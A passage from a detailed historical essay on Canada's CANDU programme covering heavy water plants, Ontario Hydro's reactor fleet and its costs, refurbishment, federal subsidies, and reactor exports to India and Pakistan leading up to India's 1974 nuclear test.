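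The budget rose to $34 million in 1965 and $63.5 million in 1967. Workers finished the plant that July, but it produced nothing. Spevack's design used seawater, which corroded the equipment badly. AECL had to buy heavy water from the United States in 1968 because Glace Bay had supplied none, and the province dismissed Spevack the same year. By 1970 Nova Scotians had spent about $100 million, including interest. The federal government then committed another $42 million, and in 1971 AECL took on rebuilding the plant to use fresh water. The plant finally made heavy water in 1976, twelve years after construction began.

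The Glace Bay heavy water plant was due for completion in 1967 but first produced heavy water in 1976, according to both Historic Nova Scotia and *Heavy water makes heavy weather*, a case history in the journal *Cost Engineering*. The case history adds that the rebuilt plant started at only 20% of its original design capacity. Its summary begins, "Not often is a process plant built that does not work at all". The summary also dates the start of operation to 1960, which cannot be right, because AECL had not yet asked for bids then, and a newspaper report of October 1965, *Heavy Water Plant*, describes Glace Bay as still under construction.

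The plant's poor location was a political choice, but location alone does not explain the failure. Canadian General Electric built a second plant at Port Hawkesbury, also in Cape Breton, which was running by 1971. That plant also had plenty of early trouble, but it used fresh water and worked much better. Using seawater and staking so much on an untried company probably did more damage than building in Cape Breton.

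### Shortage, then surplus

Canada had spent years trying to replace its American supplier of heavy water, and the delays at Glace Bay came as Ontario was building large reactors. According to Brown, AECL asked the Soviet Union about buying heavy water. In 1972 it shut down Gentilly-1, its prototype in Quebec, to use the heavy water in other reactors.

Ontario Hydro was worried enough to want its own plant. AECL built one for it at Bruce, and production began in June 1973. At first the plant's boilers burned imported oil, and Douglas Point, a small CANDU station next door, supplied additional steam. The much larger Bruce A reactors later took over. This suited CANDU, since one set of reactors could supply the heat to make heavy water for the next.

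*Heavy water plant model*, a catalogue entry from the museum organisation Ingenium, records that planning for further plants at Bruce began in 1976. By about 1980, four Canadian plants, two of them at Bruce, were making more than 2,000 tonnes of heavy water a year. That was enough to fill four CANDU 6 reactors annually, but utilities had nearly stopped ordering them. When demand collapsed in 1979, AECL had been about to commit to an industrial prototype of a process that used aminomethane instead of hydrogen sulphide.

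Three of the four plants soon closed, including Glace Bay in 1985, after less than ten years of production. Part of the remaining Bruce plant ran until 1997, according to Miller, or 1998, according to World Nuclear News' *Canadian firms team up for heavy water production* (2024). Demolition there ended in 2006. The surplus of heavy water was large enough for the Sudbury Neutrino Observatory to use 1,000 tonnes of it to detect neutrinos.

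Reactors lose little heavy water, which was good for their owners but bad for the producers. An enrichment plant keeps its customers for as long as their reactors run, but a heavy-water plant that has filled a country's reactors can sell only small top-ups unless someone orders new ones. Canada built its heavy-water plants for a growing fleet, and they lost most of their purpose when the fleet stopped growing.

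### What else came from abroad

CANDU also depended on imported zirconium for its tubes and fuel sheaths. Canadian factories learned to make the parts, but Canada did not refine the metal and bought much of it from American producers. Other countries made zirconium too, so this dependence was weaker than dependence on enriched uranium in the 1960s.

Some early CANDUs contained enriched uranium. When a reactor's power drops, the fission product xenon-135 builds up and absorbs so many neutrons that operators may have to wait more than a day to restart. Operators of the Bruce A reactors could overcome the xenon by inserting booster rods of highly enriched uranium, which had to come from abroad. The rods were a convenience for restarting, and the reactors could run without them. The CANDU 6 overcame the xenon by withdrawing neutron-absorbing rods instead.

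Part of the industry was also American-owned. General Electric owned most of Canadian General Electric, which built the first CANDU prototype and the Port Hawkesbury plant. This gave General Electric a large role in the programme but not control of the technology, because AECL owned the design. AECL later took over the Port Hawkesbury plant too.

### Supplying new reactors

Canada has plans for new CANDUs but no plant that can produce the heavy water to fill them. Reevely (2026), in *Canada's plan for new Candu reactors depends on heavy water*, reports that officials preparing a presentation for the federal energy minister concluded that new domestic heavy water plants were "almost certainly required". They expected Canada to need significant amounts by the mid-2030s and found no meaningful quantity for sale on the open market. According to Reevely, only India still makes much heavy water,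 and it keeps all of it for its own use.

The industry had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, when AECL (2024), Canadian Nuclear Laboratories and AtkinsRéalis, which holds the CANDU licence, agreed to explore heavy water production and accepted that new reactors would require new facilities in Canada. In its nuclear strategy, published in June, Natural Resources Canada (2026) committed only to assessing the supply of heavy water, along with heavy forgings and nuclear-grade alloys. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (2025) also has an agreement with Isowater, a Canadian company that refines and recycles heavy water, but that work is for electronics and medical research, not power reactors.

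To get heavy water sooner, AtkinsRéalis signed a memorandum of understanding with Argentina's atomic energy commission in May 2025 to restart an idle plant in Neuquén province and buy its output over the long term. The company expected production "as early as 2027" and also planned for similar plants in Canada (AtkinsRéalis, 2025).

That date now looks very optimistic. El Economista's *La PIAP vuelve al centro de la escena* (2026) reported in June that the plant had been idle since 2017. Two Argentine companies, SAESA and Spark, were proposing to spend US$120 million to reopen it, which would take about 36 months from approval. The government would also have to hold a public tender, according to Diario Panorama's *El plan del Gobierno para reactivar una planta nuclear* (2026). On the companies' schedule, production could not begin before the middle of 2029. At the plant's capacity of about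 200 tonnes a year, filling a single CANDU 6 would then take more than two years.

The price is just as uncertain. Brown gives US$110,000 per tonne for 2023, and Diario Panorama gives US$70,000, both far below Miller's 2001 figure. But Diario Panorama also reports that the Argentine plant could export US$80 million worth a year. At US$70,000 per tonne, that would be more than 1,100 tonnes, over five times what the plant can make. If the plant exported its full capacity, the price would have to be about US$400,000 per tonne, which is more believable and would put the first fill of a CANDU 6 at US$180 million.

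A new Canadian plant would not have to use hydrogen sulphide, which is toxic and corrosive. AECL spent decades developing a water-repellent catalyst that lets deuterium pass directly between hydrogen gas and water, and tested the method in a prototype at a small hydrogen plant in Hamilton, Ontario. Miller expected this method to become the standard way to make heavy water, ideally alongside large-scale electrolysis. But such a plant can extract only the deuterium in its hydrogen supply, so it needs a very large hydrogen producer as a partner.

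Canada can also reuse heavy water from reactors that close, as it did with Gentilly-1, although operators may first have to remove the tritium. The officials who briefed the minister still thought new heavy-water plants were almost certainly necessary. Investors will probably want firm reactor orders before they pay for a plant, while a utility will want to know where its heavy water will come from before it orders a reactor. In the 1970s governments and Ontario Hydro avoided this problem by building plants ahead of demand, and most of those plants closed within a few years of reaching full production.

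## Building the Canadian fleet and what it cost

Canada built 22 commercial CANDU reactors and three prototypes. Ontario Hydro, the province's public utility, bought 20 of the commercial units, managed their construction and ran them. Its repeated orders allowed Canada, which had about 20 million people in the mid-1960s, to take its own reactor from the laboratory to a full fleet. Ontario's electricity customers paid much of the cost when stations ran late or broke down.

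### A public designer and a public buyer

Ontario Hydro was involved in CANDU before the reactor was designed. Its chief engineer, Richard Hearn, sat on AECL's first board, and another Hydro engineer, Harold Smith, led the team that began studying power reactors in 1954. In *A Short History of the CANDU Nuclear Power System*, Brooks (1993) considers this collaboration crucial to the programme's success. Brooks, a former chief engineer of AECL, wrote the history for a public hearing on Ontario Hydro's expansion plans.

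AECL at first expected private companies to compete to design reactors. It asked seven companies for proposals for the first prototype, the Nuclear Power Demonstration (NPD), and chose Canadian General Electric, which offered $2 million of its own money toward the nuclear part of the plant. AECL paid for the rest of that part. Ontario Hydro supplied the turbine and generator, operated the station and bought the reactor's steam at a price based on the cost of coal-fired power.

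Smith then persuaded AECL to rely on a single reactor designer instead of competing ones. According to McConnell (2010), in *Why Ontario Generates So Much Electricity From Nuclear Energy*, Hydro's planners had told Smith that a reactor would have to produce at least 500 megawatts to compete with large coal-fired units. Canada would need only a few stations of that size, too little work for two design organisations. Smith thought the single designer should be publicly owned because it would be a monopoly. AECL set up a design division in Toronto in 1958, and private firms competed to supply the components and fuel.

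McConnell, who ran NPD and spent 34 years at Ontario Hydro, calls the decision "a terrible blow" to Canadian General Electric. The company sold one reactor, to Pakistan, but by the late 1960s it had stopped selling reactors and was making fuel and fuelling machines instead. Brooks gives two of the reasons: no large CANDU was yet running to show foreign buyers, and Ontario Hydro did not want to depend on a private monopoly.

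### From NPD to Darlington

NPD produced only 20 megawatts. In 1957 AECL and Hydro stopped work on it to replace the planned pressure vessel with pressure tubes. By then the estimated cost of finishing the original design had reached about $34 million, double the first estimate. From 1962 the redesigned reactor showed that pressure tubes, short fuel bundles and refuelling at full power could work together. After a large leak of heavy water from a fuelling machine, Hydro's operators developed a system to recover heavy-water vapour from the air, and later stations adopted it.

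Douglas Point, on Lake Huron, was ten times as powerful and performed much worse. AECL owned it, while Hydro managed its construction, operated it and bought its electricity at a price matching the cost of coal power. It entered service in 1968, four years late. Heavy water leaked from valves and flanges, and radioactive corrosion products collected inside the pipes. Hydro was not interested in buying the station. But Canadian firms had supplied about 71% of its components and materials, and AECL's design team, few of whom had designed a power station before, gained experience they used at Pickering.

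Smith wanted the federal and Ontario governments to commit before Hydro built a commercial station at Pickering, on the edge of Toronto. Hydro agreed to pay what two coal-fired units of the same size would have cost. Ottawa paid 54% of the extra cost of the first two reactors, and Ontario paid 46%. If the reactors produced cheaper power than Hydro's new coal station at Lambton, the governments would recover their money from the savings. If the reactors failed, Hydro could still lose its own share.

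NPD, Douglas Point and Pickering, which McConnell describes as three steps, overlapped. The federal cabinet approved Douglas Point three years before NPD produced any power. In 1965, before Douglas Point had started up, Hydro decided to add two more reactors at Pickering entirely at its own expense. It also committed to the first Bruce station before Pickering was running. Engineers could learn from the problems of building each plant, but they had little operating experience to guide the next order.

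The early results justified the risk. Pickering's first four units were available to produce an average of 75% of their maximum output from their entry into service until the end of 1977, despite a strike and the replacement of some badly installed pressure tubes. Once Bruce A was also running, the two stations' eight reactors averaged 83% over the next five years. Hydro then built three more stations, and Quebec and New Brunswick each bought a CANDU 6.

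| Station | Reactors | Megawatts each | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering A | 4 | 515 | 1971–73 |
| Bruce A | 4 | 848 | 1977–79 |
| Gentilly-2, Quebec | 1 | 638 | 1983 |
| Point Lepreau, New Brunswick | 1 | 635 | 1983 |
| Pickering B | 4 | 516 | 1983–86 |
| Bruce B | 4 | 860 | 1984–87 |
| Darlington | 4 | 881 | 1990–93 |

### What repeat orders made possible

Ontario Hydro's 20 reactors came in only two basic sizes. When the utility added the second pair at Pickering, it extended most of the original supply contracts on favourable terms. Construction crews moved from one unit to the next, and operators trained on one reactor could work on its neighbours. Research into a fault in one unit could also help the others.

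An independent inquiry for the Ontario government found in 1989 that these stations were among the cheapest in the world. It compared the levelized cost of nuclear electricity, which is a station's total cost spread over the power it is expected to produce in its lifetime. Ontario Hydro's was 2.31 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour, against 2.53 in France, 2.72 in Belgium and 4.03 in Japan. The gap with France disappeared after the panel adjusted for Ontario's better sites, where four reactors could share one location and draw cooling water from a lake. The panel also warned that exchange rates made such comparisons uncertain.

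A levelized cost is partly a forecast, since it depends on the reactors running well for decades. Ontario Hydro had 16 commercial reactors in service at the time of the inquiry and shut down half of them within ten years. The stations were cheap by international standards in the 1980s, but the inquiry could not have foreseen the cost of their later repairs and idle years.

Hydro's size also had a drawback for AECL. From Pickering B onwards, the utility did more of the detailed engineering itself while AECL concentrated on the CANDU 6. Brooks writes that Canada effectively had two CANDU design teams and that coordination between them suffered. This was close to the duplication Smith had wanted to avoid. The two organisations did not adopt a joint plan to reverse it until 1991. By then they had little left to design together, because Ontario had surplus generating capacity and a new provincial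 government had placed a moratorium on nuclear construction.

### Darlington's overrun

When construction of Darlington began in 1981, Ontario Hydro expected the station to cost $7.4 billion, including inflation until its planned completion in 1988. The estimate had reached $13.8 billion by 1993, or about $3,900 per kilowatt. Nixon (1993), in a background paper on nuclear power for Canada's Parliament, breaks down the increase:

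| Cause | Added cost, billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Delay, mainly through extra interest | 3.3 |
| Changes in Hydro's financial policies | 1.2 |
| More complex design and construction than expected | 1.0 |
| Design changes, mostly to meet new regulations | 0.9 |

These add up to $6.4 billion, an 86% increase. Nixon's text gives the increase as $6.8 billion, which must be a slip.

Construction problems caused about half the delay. Hydro caused some of the rest by postponing two of the four reactors for two years to reduce its capital spending. The postponement was expensive because Hydro had already borrowed heavily and was paying interest on a station that was not yet earning revenue. Among other financial changes, Hydro began charging staff training to the project, so part of the cost increase was an expense it had previously recorded elsewhere.

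Little of this overrun was due to heavy water or natural uranium. A light-water station built under the same rules and delays would also have accumulated interest. But CANDU's fuel advantage could do little to offset the overrun. Hydro's 1988 estimate for another station like Darlington, on an existing site, attributed 66% of the cost of electricity to capital and only 7% to buying fuel, from mining the uranium to making the bundles.

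Darlington also started badly. Pressure pulses from the coolant pumps shook and damaged the fuel bundles, and the generator shafts cracked. The first reactor to start produced only 30% of its possible output in its first three and a half years. Engineers stopped the vibration by fitting different pump impellers, and the manufacturer had to redesign the shafts.

### The shutdowns of the 1990s

After a pressure tube burst at Pickering in 1983, Hydro replaced the tubes in all four Pickering A reactors. The direct cost for the first two was $402 million. Hydro also had to buy or generate replacement power, at $200,000 to $250,000 a day for each idle reactor. The first tube replacement took four years, so at that rate the replacement power for that reactor would have cost $290 million to $365 million. The work on the fourth reactor took 19 months.

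At Bruce A, cuts to maintenance budgets in the mid-1980s left a growing backlog of repairs. Steam generator tubes leaked, and fuel bundles wore grooves in the pressure tubes. Engineers also found that the shutdown systems at both Bruce stations might not have enough margin in a severe loss of coolant, so Hydro had to limit all eight reactors to 60% of full power for a time. In 1993 it put off about $3 billion of major work at Bruce A, including new pressure tubes.

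Poor management made the technical problems worse. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Canada*, staff had modified the stations without updating the drawings, and Hydro had stopped sharing operating experience with the reactor's designer. An audit in 1997 and 1998 concluded that fixing these problems at every station would take 4,000 more workers. Hydro instead closed the remaining Pickering A and Bruce A reactors and moved their staff to the 12 newer units. It had already shut one Bruce reactor in 1995, after workers left a lead blanket inside a steam generator.

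The closures removed seven working reactors, more than a third of Hydro's fleet. According to McConnell, Ontario had to import up to 7% of its electricity in some years between 1997 and 2003. The province had uranium, heavy water and a fuel industry of its own, but it had let its ability to maintain the stations decline. Hydro's successor companies returned six of the eight idle reactors to service between 2003 and 2012 and never restarted the other two.

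### Ontario Hydro's debt

Ontario Hydro paid for new stations by issuing bonds. Once a station entered service, customers paid the interest and depreciation through their bills. McConnell points out that this was normal for a public utility and that rates covered Hydro's costs each year. Debt on that scale is manageable while the stations earn enough to service it, but by the late 1990s Hydro owed money on idle reactors, and the province planned to open the electricity market to competitors.

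When Ontario broke up the utility in 1999, the utility had about $38 billion in debt and other liabilities. Darlington's construction cost equaled more than a third of that. Ontario Clean Air Alliance's *The Darlington Re-Build Consumer Protection Plan* reports that the province kept $19.4 billion of debt and unfunded liabilities out of the new generating company, Ontario Power Generation, so that it would be solvent. Customers then paid a special charge on their electricity bills for years to help pay off the debt.

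The Alliance, which campaigns against nuclear power, calls this sum "stranded nuclear debt" and blames cost overruns and poor reactor performance. Nuclear stations were very probably the largest cause, given what they had cost and how many were idle. But Hydro had also borrowed for dams, coal stations and transmission lines, and the new company inherited all the generating plants. The $19.4 billion was the part of Hydro's obligations that its successors could not be expected to carry, not the amount Hydro had borrowed to build reactors, so the exact nuclear share can't be worked out from it.

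The Alliance also calculates that Ontario's nuclear projects exceeded their budgets by 150% on average. Its list includes Douglas Point and NPD, and if each project counts equally, NPD, a 20-megawatt prototype, affects the average as much as Darlington does. Darlington exceeded its 1981 estimate by 86%.

### Refurbishing the reactors

A refurbishment replaces the pressure tubes and other worn parts so that a CANDU can run for another 25 to 30 years or more. The first projects went far over budget, but recent ones have gone much better.

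| Project | Budget or first estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pickering 1, 2004–05 | Less than half the final cost | More than US$1,600 per kilowatt; owner retired units 2 and 3 |
| Bruce 1 and 2, 2005–12 | $2.75 billion | Estimate reached $4.8 billion in 2010 |
| Point Lepreau, 2008–12 | $1.4 billion, 18 months | About $2 billion over budget; 54 months |
| Darlington 1–4, 2016–26 | $12.8 billion | $150 million under budget and four months early |
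| Bruce 3–8, 2020–33 | $13 billion in 2014 dollars | Units 6 and 3 back in service; units 4 and 5 under way |
| Pickering 5–8, from 2026 | $26.8 billion | Site work began in September 2026 |

Refurbishment at Darlington got faster with repetition. The first reactor took 44 months and the last took 32, and the owner reconnected the fourth reactor to the grid in March 2026. At Bruce, unit 3 returned to service in June 2026, more than seven months ahead of schedule. The owners also spent several years planning these projects, and the Darlington team practised on a full-scale model of the reactor before starting.

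New Brunswick's only reactor, Point Lepreau, supplied about a quarter of the province's electricity and was the first CANDU 6 to be fully refurbished. Workers had to remove and reinstall all 380 calandria tubes because of faulty seals. The province had no second unit on which to apply what they learned, and South Korea's first refurbishment benefited from the experience instead. In 2012, Quebec's government decided to close Gentilly-2 rather than spend a budgeted $1.9 billion on a similar refurbishment. Both reactors had run well, but because each province owned only one, it bore the full risk of a major repair and could save little by repeating the work.

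It is not yet clear whether Ontario's recent success justifies refurbishing Pickering, which is budgeted at about $13,000 per kilowatt, compared with $3,600 at Darlington. The figures are in dollars of different years, and only Pickering's includes new boilers. Even so, Pickering's smaller reactors will produce much less electricity for the money. By December 2026, six of Canada's 17 remaining commercial reactors were out of service for refurbishment.

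### Federal research and subsidies

Ottawa's support for AECL came on top of what the utilities spent. Bratt puts federal research funding from 1952 to 1997 at $4.36 billion, labelled in his table as 1997 dollars, but he seems to have added the yearly amounts without adjusting for inflation. His totals for the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s exactly match the sums of the yearly figures in Adams (2006), *Federal Government Subsidies to Atomic Energy of Canada Limited*, which are in the dollars of each year. Applying Adams's price index to those yearly figures brings the total to about $10 billion in 1997 dollars.

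Some of that research had little to do with CANDU. The NRU reactor at Chalk River made medical isotopes used around the world, and the physicist Bertram Brockhouse shared a Nobel Prize for research that depended on the reactor. But the research total leaves out much of what Ottawa spent on CANDU, including prototypes and the rescue of the heavy-water plants.

Adams, of the anti-nuclear group Energy Probe, includes these costs and offers three totals for 1953 to 2006:

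| Method | Total, billions of dollars | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation only | 20.9 | The money spent, in 2005 dollars |
| Federal borrowing costs | 74.9 | The money spent plus compound interest, if Ottawa borrowed all of it |
| Investment return | 194.6 | What the money would have been worth if it had earned 7.5% a year above inflation |

The first total is the best measure of what Ottawa spent. About three-fifths of it went to research, and a single $2.3 billion payment in 2006 made up another 11%. Adams leaves out export loans, which Canada expected to recover, and Ontario's own spending.

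The largest total depends heavily on its assumed return. At 7.5% a year above inflation, money grows 43-fold in real terms over 52 years, so with inflation included, the $66 million that AECL received in fiscal 1953 becomes $21.7 billion. Adams defends the rate by noting that Canadian shares earned about 7% above inflation over the period. Comparing AECL with shares is a reasonable test of whether it was a good financial investment. A fair comparison would also compound the benefits, such as cheaper electricity in the 1970s, but Adams does not attempt this.

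### Jobs and avoided coal

AECL's supporters point to the employment it creates. PwC's *Socioeconomic Impact Assessment* (2025), which AECL commissioned, estimates that the company supported almost 13,000 jobs and $1.7 billion of Canada's economic output in the 2023–24 fiscal year. PwC counted staff at AECL-owned laboratories, workers at the laboratories' suppliers, and jobs supported by both groups' spending.

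The result is a gross figure, so it does not subtract the jobs the same public money could have supported elsewhere. It also leaves out the power stations. Most of AECL's spending now goes on cleaning up old nuclear sites and managing radioactive waste. This work employs people, but it is a cost of the earlier programme, so counting it as a benefit of CANDU would be misleading.

In its 2017 energy plan, Ontario's government expected the refurbishment and continued operation of Darlington to add $90 billion to the province's economy and support an average of 14,200 jobs a year. The $90 billion covers one station over several decades, so it cannot be added to PwC's figure.

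The saving in imported fuel is easier to estimate. According to the World Nuclear Association, Canada's reactors produced 85.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025. A coal station that was 36% efficient, burning coal that holds 27 gigajoules per tonne, would need about 32 million tonnes to produce the same amount. Nixon's figure of 2,100 tonnes per megawatt-year gives only 20 million, but a station would have to be about 60% efficient to use so little. Either quantity would have meant very large coal imports from the United States, Ontario's cheapest source. Smith of Canadian General Electric was worried about that dependence in 1960.

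This saving came from choosing nuclear power, since a light-water fleet would have avoided burning the same coal. Ontario has also closed its coal stations, so it would now probably replace much of any lost nuclear output with natural gas.

### What enrichment would have cost

The saving that belongs to CANDU alone is the enrichment its fuel does not need. One gigawatt-year is 8.76 terawatt-hours, so Canada's output in 2025 came to 9.75 gigawatt-years. A light-water fleet using typical 4.5% enriched fuel needs about 169,000 SWU for each gigawatt-year:

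9.75 × 169,000 = 1.65 million SWU a year

A burnup of 50 gigawatt-days per tonne instead of 45 would reduce the annual requirement from 1.65 million SWU to about 1.5 million. At US$200 per SWU, a round figure close to spot prices in 2025, 1.65 million SWU would cost US$330 million a year, or roughly C$455 million. That is half a Canadian cent per kilowatt-hour. Each US$50 change in the price per SWU would change the annual bill by about US$80 million.

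This estimate covers enrichment only. The light-water fleet would also need about 780 more tonnes of natural uranium a year, and converting uranium to gas for enrichment would add to its costs. But the CANDU fleet has required spending on heavy water, tritium removal, replacement pressure tubes and the storage of much more spent fuel. A full comparison would need the construction and repair costs of a light-water fleet that Canada never built.

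The enrichment saving is also small beside the public money spent on the design. Adams's inflation-only total is about C$32 billion in 2025 dollars, or roughly 70 years of enrichment savings at this rate. Canada would have spent something on nuclear research whichever reactor it chose, so CANDU did not cause the whole expense. But the enrichment savings alone would be a weak financial case for developing it.

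The current price also comes from a market with several suppliers. In the 1960s, a Canadian light-water fleet would have depended on the United States government for both the price and the permission to buy. If Washington had refused to sell, Canada would have lost the output of its nuclear stations, which by the early 1990s produced half of Ontario's electricity.

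## Sales to India and Pakistan, and the Indian test of 1974

Canada agreed to its first reactor export, to India, in April 1956, six years before its own first nuclear power station ran. Pakistan bought a reactor in 1965, partly because India had one. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from that first reactor, and by the end of 1976 Canada had broken off nuclear cooperation with both countries.

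### CIRUS, 1956

The first export was a research reactor modelled on NRX at Chalk River. It produced 40 megawatts of heat and no electricity. According to *Nuclear Supply Dynamics* (Choi, 2012), a doctoral thesis on competition among nuclear exporters, the reactor served a plan by Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran India's nuclear programme. He wanted natural-uranium reactors to make plutonium for a second generation of reactors, which would help convert India's abundant thorium into fuel for a third. Extracting plutonium from spent fuel was therefore an open part of India's civil programme.

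Canada offered the reactor in 1955 under the Colombo Plan, a Commonwealth aid scheme for Asia. *Nuclear Power Is Not Just Economics*, a history based on Pakistani, Canadian and British archives, finds that Ottawa wanted to counter a Soviet loan for Indian steelmaking and to draw attention to Canada's nuclear industry ahead of the Americans and the British. AECL had no power reactor ready to sell, and officials hoped a research reactor would not make Pakistan envious. *Past CANDU Sales* (1996), a critical history by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, puts the reactor's cost at about $17 million, of which Canada gave $9.5 million as aid.

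Canadian officials knew that the reactor would make plutonium, and in October 1955 they asked India to return the spent fuel. Choi writes that Bhabha and Prime Minister Nehru considered the request a challenge to Indian sovereignty. Bhabha proposed leaving the fuel out of the agreement, and Lester Pearson, Canada's foreign minister, accepted. The archive summary *CIRUS Reactor* (1956) confirms that the two governments put off deciding who would supply the fuel.

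The agreement contained one safeguard, a promise to use the reactor and its products "for peaceful purposes only". Canada could inspect the reactor only if India used Canadian fuel, and India soon made its own. Canadian officials hoped that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which did not yet exist, would deal with the problem.

The United States sold India the heavy water for the reactor, whose name, CIRUS, stands for Canada-India Reactor, United States. Washington at first proposed safeguards on the heavy water too. Bhabha called them an insult, and Lewis Strauss of the American Atomic Energy Commission advised President Eisenhower to relax them. In the end, the American contract also included a promise of peaceful use without defining the term.

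CIRUS started up in July 1960. Choi gives its capacity as 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, which is about right. A natural-uranium reactor makes roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so 40 megawatts for 280 days would yield 10 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb.

### Rajasthan, 1963 and 1966

In December 1963 Canada agreed to help India build a 200-megawatt CANDU in Rajasthan. It was a twin of Douglas Point, which Canada had not yet finished. The agreement, whose text appears in the IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Agreement Between the Agency, Canada and India* (1974), required AECL to provide the design and detailed drawings for everything up to the steam-raising equipment, while India designed the rest. According to CCNR, AECL charged nothing for this information. The governments added a second reactor exactly three years later. Indian content rose from 55%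 in the first reactor to 75% in the second.

Canada lent India the money to buy Canadian goods and services. CCNR gives $35 million for the first reactor and $38.5 million for the second. Bratt lists only $33.5 million for both, but that figure may cover just one.

The safeguards were far stronger than those on CIRUS:

- India promised to use the fissile material produced in the station only for peaceful purposes.
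- It had to keep records, report every quarter and tell Canada in advance where spent fuel was going.
- Canadian representatives could ask to see any part of the station, and any other place that held its fuel or plutonium.
- The same rules applied to Douglas Point, so Indian representatives could inspect a reactor in Ontario.

The safeguards agreement for Rajasthan plainly covered plutonium produced there, although Choi writes that it did not. A letter of 1966 also gave inspectors access to the material "wherever located". The agreement's weaknesses were that it did not define "peaceful" and did not apply to CIRUS. The IAEA took over the inspections in September 1971. Its opening inventory listed 3,418 fuel bundles, two of which India had already sent to its main nuclear research centre.

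Some Canadian officials wanted to use the Rajasthan sale to obtain better safeguards on CIRUS. One Canadian negotiator later admitted, "We knew that reactor was naked." AECL and its industrial partners opposed using the sale as leverage because they feared losing the order to General Electric, which was offering light-water reactors on generous terms.

The argument returned in 1966, when Paul Martin, then foreign minister, wanted to make the loan for the second reactor conditional on tighter international safeguards. Pearson, by now prime minister, worried about a serious quarrel with India, and the cabinet approved the loan with the existing safeguards.

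### KANUPP, 1965

Canada's gift to India made a reactor politically necessary for Pakistan. Ishrat Usmani, head of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission, and his colleague, the physicist Abdus Salam, favoured natural uranium because Pakistan seemed to have its own deposits and could avoid depending on American enrichment. The archival history calls that dependence a sensitive matter for any former colony. Independence from American fuel is easier to document as a motive for buying a CANDU in 1962 than for designing one in 1954.

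Usmani negotiated with Britain and Canada at the same time. Electricity from a British graphite reactor would have cost 9.5 mills per kilowatt-hour (a mill is a tenth of a US cent), compared with about 7 from Karachi's gas-fired stations. The British Treasury would not subsidise the difference. Canadian General Electric promised a little over 6 mills, but the project's economics depended on loans at an overall interest rate of 4%.

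Canada's finance department opposed selling Pakistan a reactor because the country had plenty of natural gas and doubtful credit. World Bank officials thought developing countries should not buy such an immature technology. Canada's diplomats replied that refusing Pakistan after helping India would push an uneasy ally towards the communist powers. The diplomats won, and Canada financed the entire foreign-currency cost of about $48 million. The two governments signed the construction agreement at Karachi on 24 December 1965 (Canada, Department of External Affairs, *Atomic energy*, 1965).

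A 1959 agreement had already given Canada the right to inspect nuclear facilities in Pakistan. After China's first nuclear test in October 1964 and talk of an Indian bomb, Pakistan's foreign ministry demanded the same terms India had for Rajasthan. Canada's February 1965 draft would have brought in the IAEA after one year. Canada dropped that clause to reach a deal, and Pakistan later refused to add it.

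The United States then obtained the safeguards that Canada had given up. In 1969 the Karachi Nuclear Power Plant, or KANUPP, was almost complete, but Canada had no heavy water to send because its heavy-water plants were late. This gave Washington a veto over the reactor's first start-up, and it would supply heavy water only if Pakistan accepted IAEA safeguards. Pakistan's atomic commission considered stopping work in protest, but the government gave in because it would otherwise have owned an expensive reactor it could not start.

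### Why diversion is harder to detect

The longer fuel stays in a reactor's core, the less suitable its plutonium is for weapons. Plutonium-239, the isotope that bomb designers want, forms first. Some of it later captures another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, which emits neutrons spontaneously and can make a bomb go off too early. A weapons programme therefore removes fuel long before it reaches normal burnup.

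Removing fuel early from a light-water reactor would take an extra shutdown, and inspectors can seal the reactor vessel between refuellings. They cannot rely on such a seal at a CANDU, which refuels while running. Because a CANDU uses natural uranium, a country with its own mines and fuel factory can also load bundles that no foreign supplier has counted. Bratt cites a 1977 American policy review that found the CANDU "more suitable for reliable weapons".

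Suppose the operator of a CANDU 6 removed some fuel after 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne instead of the usual 7,500. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, each tonne would contain about 0.9 kilograms. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the amount that could make a bomb, so the operator would need about 9 tonnes of fuel, or roughly 440 bundles, a tenth of the core. Running the entire core this way would take more than 100 new bundles a day instead of 14, which would be very hard to hide, so diverting a small part of the fuel is the more serious worry.

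Inspectors therefore have to follow the fuel continuously. Radiation detectors near the core register bundles as they leave, and other detectors count them on the way to the storage pool. Cameras monitor the pool, and inspectors seal stacks of bundles they have checked. They also compare the counts with the station's fuel and power records. The Rajasthan procedures of 1966 also required a prompt report of any significant change in the fuelling programme, because early refuelling is a warning sign.

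These methods make it difficult to divert fuel secretly from an inspected CANDU. They cannot physically stop a government from taking the fuel openly, and they do not help at a reactor that inspectors have no right to enter, as was the case at CIRUS in 1974.

### The explosion of May 1974

In 1958 India decided to build a plant at Trombay, near Bombay, to extract plutonium from spent fuel. An American company, Vitro International, supplied a blueprint of the site, and Indian engineers learned the main chemical process from declassified papers. The plant separated its first weapons-grade plutonium from CIRUS fuel in 1964. After China's nuclear test that October, Prime Minister Shastri approved research into "peaceful nuclear explosions" for tunnelling and excavation.

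Canada had several warnings that India might build a bomb. In 1965 Britain's defence minister told his Canadian counterpart, wrongly, that India was preparing a test for that year. American intelligence warned the same year that India might use Canadian technology to make a bomb. In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, raised the matter with India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded its device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. CCNR gives the yield as 12 kilotons. The device's plutonium came from CIRUS (Mazer, *The Evolution of Canadian Agreements for Co-Operation in Nuclear Weapons and Technology*), but other writers often blame CANDU. Curran's (2006) review of Bratt's *The Politics of CANDU Exports*, for example, calls the plutonium "a by-product of CANDU".

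This is an understandable mistake, since the test took place in the same state as India's two CANDUs. But the first Rajasthan reactor had begun operating only in 1972 and was under IAEA inspection, while CIRUS had been running for nearly 14 years without inspection. The CIRUS and CANDU designs are still closely related, since both grew out of Canada's work on NRX.

India maintained that it had kept its promise, because the agreement did not rule out peaceful explosions. But a nuclear device for digging a canal is technically no different from a bomb, and Canada had already told India that plutonium from CIRUS could not be used in any explosive.

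India's reading had some support in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which included an article on sharing the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. But the treaty also barred countries without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives of any kind, and India had refused to sign it. The wording of the 1956 agreement left room for India's interpretation, but by 1974 India knew that Canada rejected that interpretation.

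### Canada's new rules

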